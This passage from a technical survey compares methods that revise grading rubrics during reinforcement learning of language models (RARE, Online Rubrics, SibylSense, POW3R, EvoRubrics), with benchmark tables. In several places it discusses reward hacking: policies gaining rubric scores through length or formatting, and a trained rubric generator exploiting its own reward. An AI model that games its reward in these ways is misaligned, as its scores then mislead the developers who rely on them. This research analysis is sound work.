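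The advantage of penalising flaws fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that rubrics put most of their weight on things an answer should include. Replacements that penalised flaws also stayed useful for longer. Among those that had separated the answers and were still in use on the second pass, 24.5% had become saturated, compared with 34.1% of replacements that rewarded good qualities.

GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, the initial rubrics and the revisions, and also scored the finished scripts. Human judgements give RARE some independent support. Five computer science PhD students compared 60 pairs of scripts, and their majority vote favoured RARE in 38 and the fixed rubric in 13. In a single run on WritingBench, RARE raised the score only from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10.

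*RARE* also tests for forgetting, which the EvoLM and RACE papers do not, by checking new scripts against criteria that RARE has already replaced. Halfway through training, 86.6% of scripts got full marks on the old criteria, and by the end 90.4% did. Every script had full marks when RARE replaced those criteria, but partly by luck, so a small decline was likely even without forgetting. The policy evidently kept most of what it had learned from the old criteria, at least over two passes through the data.

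Another experiment comes close to measuring how a rubric revision affects U. It uses a version of RARE in which all prompts for one type of video share a rubric. Two copies of the policy started from the same checkpoint, and one trained on the old rubric while the other trained on the revised one. The copy trained on the revised rubric led by 0.12 points after 5 updates and 0.79 after 20. A generator reward measured after only a few updates would have missed most of this benefit.

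Replacing criteria for individual prompts increased the number of calls to outside models by 7.8%. If the judge wrongly passed all eight answers, RARE would remove a criterion that the policy hasn't yet learned to meet. Sampling too few answers has a similar effect. With four answers instead of eight, 13.2% of groups would have wrongly appeared saturated.

### Adding criteria from pairs of answers

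*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria whether or not the old ones have saturated. For each prompt, the method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version, either the initial policy or the one before the latest update. OpenAI's o3-mini reads each pair and writes criteria for differences that the human-written rubric doesn't cover. It also looks for signs of reward hacking. A second step merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria, and GPT-4.1-mini scores the policy's answers on the enlarged rubric.

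Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the written criteria and some missing ones, the error in the policy's gradient is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion therefore lowers the bound. But the argument assumes that every added criterion belongs in the true reward, and one that doesn't would introduce its own error.

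They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts:

| Rubric | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| With criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| With criteria from pairs, initial policy | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| With criteria from pairs, previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

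Comparing two answers produced more useful criteria than reading one. However, the gain over human-written rubrics on AlpacaEval shrinks from about eight points to about three when scores are adjusted for length. After this adjustment, the human-written rubrics alone show no gain over the untrained model, so much of the raw improvement probably came from longer answers.

A published example suggests how the additions could encourage length. For a question about making a chemical from glyoxal, the human-written criteria offer 51 points and the 13 new ones offer 43. Several new criteria reward extra material, such as an economic analysis, purification steps and advice on scaling up. One rewards a practical alternative route, although the human-written rubric already rewards discussing alternatives. Another requires a plausible synthesis, a justification of each step and a distinction between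 established and speculative reactions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often give credit for such compound criteria when an answer meets only part of them.

In the same example, the version that uses the previous policy produces a list about protecting human neurons, which has nothing to do with the question. This may be a mistake in the figure rather than in training.

Online Rubrics was the baseline that collapsed with the smaller policy in Ding and colleagues' tests of EvoRubrics, scoring 8.0% on HealthBench Hard, far below the untrained model's 22.5%. With the larger policy it scored 37.7%, well above the untrained model's 25.9% but no better than fixed expert rubrics. The collapse may have been specific to that one run, but neither result supports adding criteria to a good expert rubric at every step.

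A more cautious approach is to add a criterion only when the existing rubric fails. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to compare two answers and propose a new criterion only if the rubric gives both the same verdicts and misses every fault the model identifies in them.

### A memory of tested criteria

The first three systems revise the rubric for each prompt separately, or at least can do so. SibylSense instead learns general lessons about writing rubrics and applies them to new prompts. Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026), in *SibylSense*, store these lessons as text in a memory and leave the generator, Qwen3-32B, unchanged. The memory develops as follows:

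1. The generator writes criteria for one of eight questions that have an expert answer.
2. GPT-4o scores the expert answer and four answers from the policy on each criterion.
3. The criterion earns the expert answer's score minus the policy's average score, with a deduction if repeated judgements disagree.
4. The memory stores the criterion under a category, and the best half of each category goes into the generator's next prompt.
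5. When the rewards level off, a policy trains by GRPO on the resulting rubrics. Its answers replace the old ones, and the process repeats.

The generator receives the expert answers only in the first pass through the eight questions. After that, it relies on the memory and the policy's answers, as it will during policy training.

The last step is a rehearsal of the inner problem. In the second toy case, the rehearsal would expose the flaw in rubric 1 when the worthless answer S appeared among the new answers and outscored the expert's. Before training the final policy, SibylSense could then add a criterion that S fails. It predicts how the policy will respond to a rubric by running the training, without computing a hypergradient.

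The final policies started from Qwen3-8B. The table gives the share of comparisons in which o4-mini, with the expert answer as its standard, preferred the trained policy to the untrained one:

| Rubrics | Medical questions | Report summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubrics from the dataset | 49.6% | – |
| Prompted with a few examples | 51.2% | 48.9% |
| SibylSense without rehearsal | 56.0% | 52.6% |
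| SibylSense with rehearsal | 60.6% | 52.9% |

Rehearsal helped with medical questions but hardly at all with summaries. In one medical example, a man had had a stroke five hours earlier. After rehearsal, the memory included a new criterion requiring the answer to explain why the recommended treatment was better than the alternatives. The old criteria had not covered this, and the expert answer explained it more clearly than the policy's newest answer.

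The memory also shows that rewarding criteria for separating expert answers from the policy's can favour formatting over content. Before rehearsal, criteria describing how the expert answers look, such as avoiding markdown, using plain text without LaTeX and writing no more than three paragraphs, earned rewards of up to 1.0, the maximum. The criterion about comparing treatments earned only 0.58. Rehearsal should make the formatting rules less useful, because once the policy follows them they no longer separate its answers from the expert's. But o4-mini also used the expert answers as its standard, so some of the 60.6% may come from matching their style.

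A criterion can also earn its reward for the wrong reason. One criterion for summaries penalises figures that don't appear in the source report. In the paper's example, the policy's summary loses to the expert's because it includes many specific figures. The paper calls these figures distracting but doesn't say that any were invented. If they all came from the report, the summary met the criterion and the judge should have passed it.

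Building the memory takes little computation. With ten criteria per rubric, 32 rounds would take about 1,600 verdicts, as many as GRPO uses for ten prompts with 16 answers each. Rehearsal takes much more computation because every repetition means training another policy.

### What training the generator adds

| | Writer of new criteria | Added cost | What a person can review | Main remaining weakness |
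|---|---|---|---|---|
| POW3R | None | No extra judge calls | The original rubric, once | Missing criteria stay missing |
| RARE | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% more calls | About 5,300 replacements | A lenient judge triggers replacement too early |
| Online Rubrics | o3-mini | About nine calls each time a prompt comes up | About eight criteria each time a prompt comes up | New criteria dilute the old and favour length |
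| SibylSense | Qwen3-32B | An extra policy run per rehearsal | One shared memory | Criteria copy the experts' style |
| EvoRubrics (trained generator) | A model the size of the policy | 1.8 times the training hours | Every new rubric | The generator can exploit its own reward |

None of these comparisons holds the update rule constant and changes only whether the generator trains, though the ablations of trained systems come closer. In EvoRubric, criteria from an untrained generator barely improved on fixed rubrics, and training the generator produced nearly all of the gain. Ding and colleagues' frozen generator did better, but training it still improved the results.

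RARE gained 3.8 points using GPT-5.4 without training it, so a strong model may not need training to write useful revisions. This comparison is rough because the tasks and scales differ, and a stronger model doesn't always give better results. Rubrics from GPT-4.1 led to slightly worse policies than rubrics from the trained generators in EvoRubric and in Chen and colleagues' tests of RACE.

Training the generator therefore looks most useful to developers who don't have access to a stronger model. A company training the strongest model available is in this position, because any outside model that revises its rubrics will be weaker than the policy and may miss the policy's subtler mistakes. POW3R also avoids the need for a stronger model to write rubrics, but people have to write all the criteria first, and its image dataset alone has 84,403 criteria.

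Human review is easiest with SibylSense. Deleting the rule against markdown from its memory would remove that rule from the generator's input for all later prompts. With a trained generator, rejecting a criterion removes it from one rubric, but the generator would still tend to write it unless the developer also trains on the rejection. With Online Rubrics, three passes over 1,500 prompts produce about 36,000 new criteria, too many for anyone to check during training.

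Freezing the generator removes only one source of bad criteria. SibylSense selects entries by their reward, and this alone put formatting rules at the top of its memory. POW3R gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary, including those that vary because the judge applies them inconsistently, although its limits prevent any criterion's weight from growing by more than a factor of about 2.2 relative to another in its category. In both systems, the judge's mistakes can still change the rubric and, through it, the policy.
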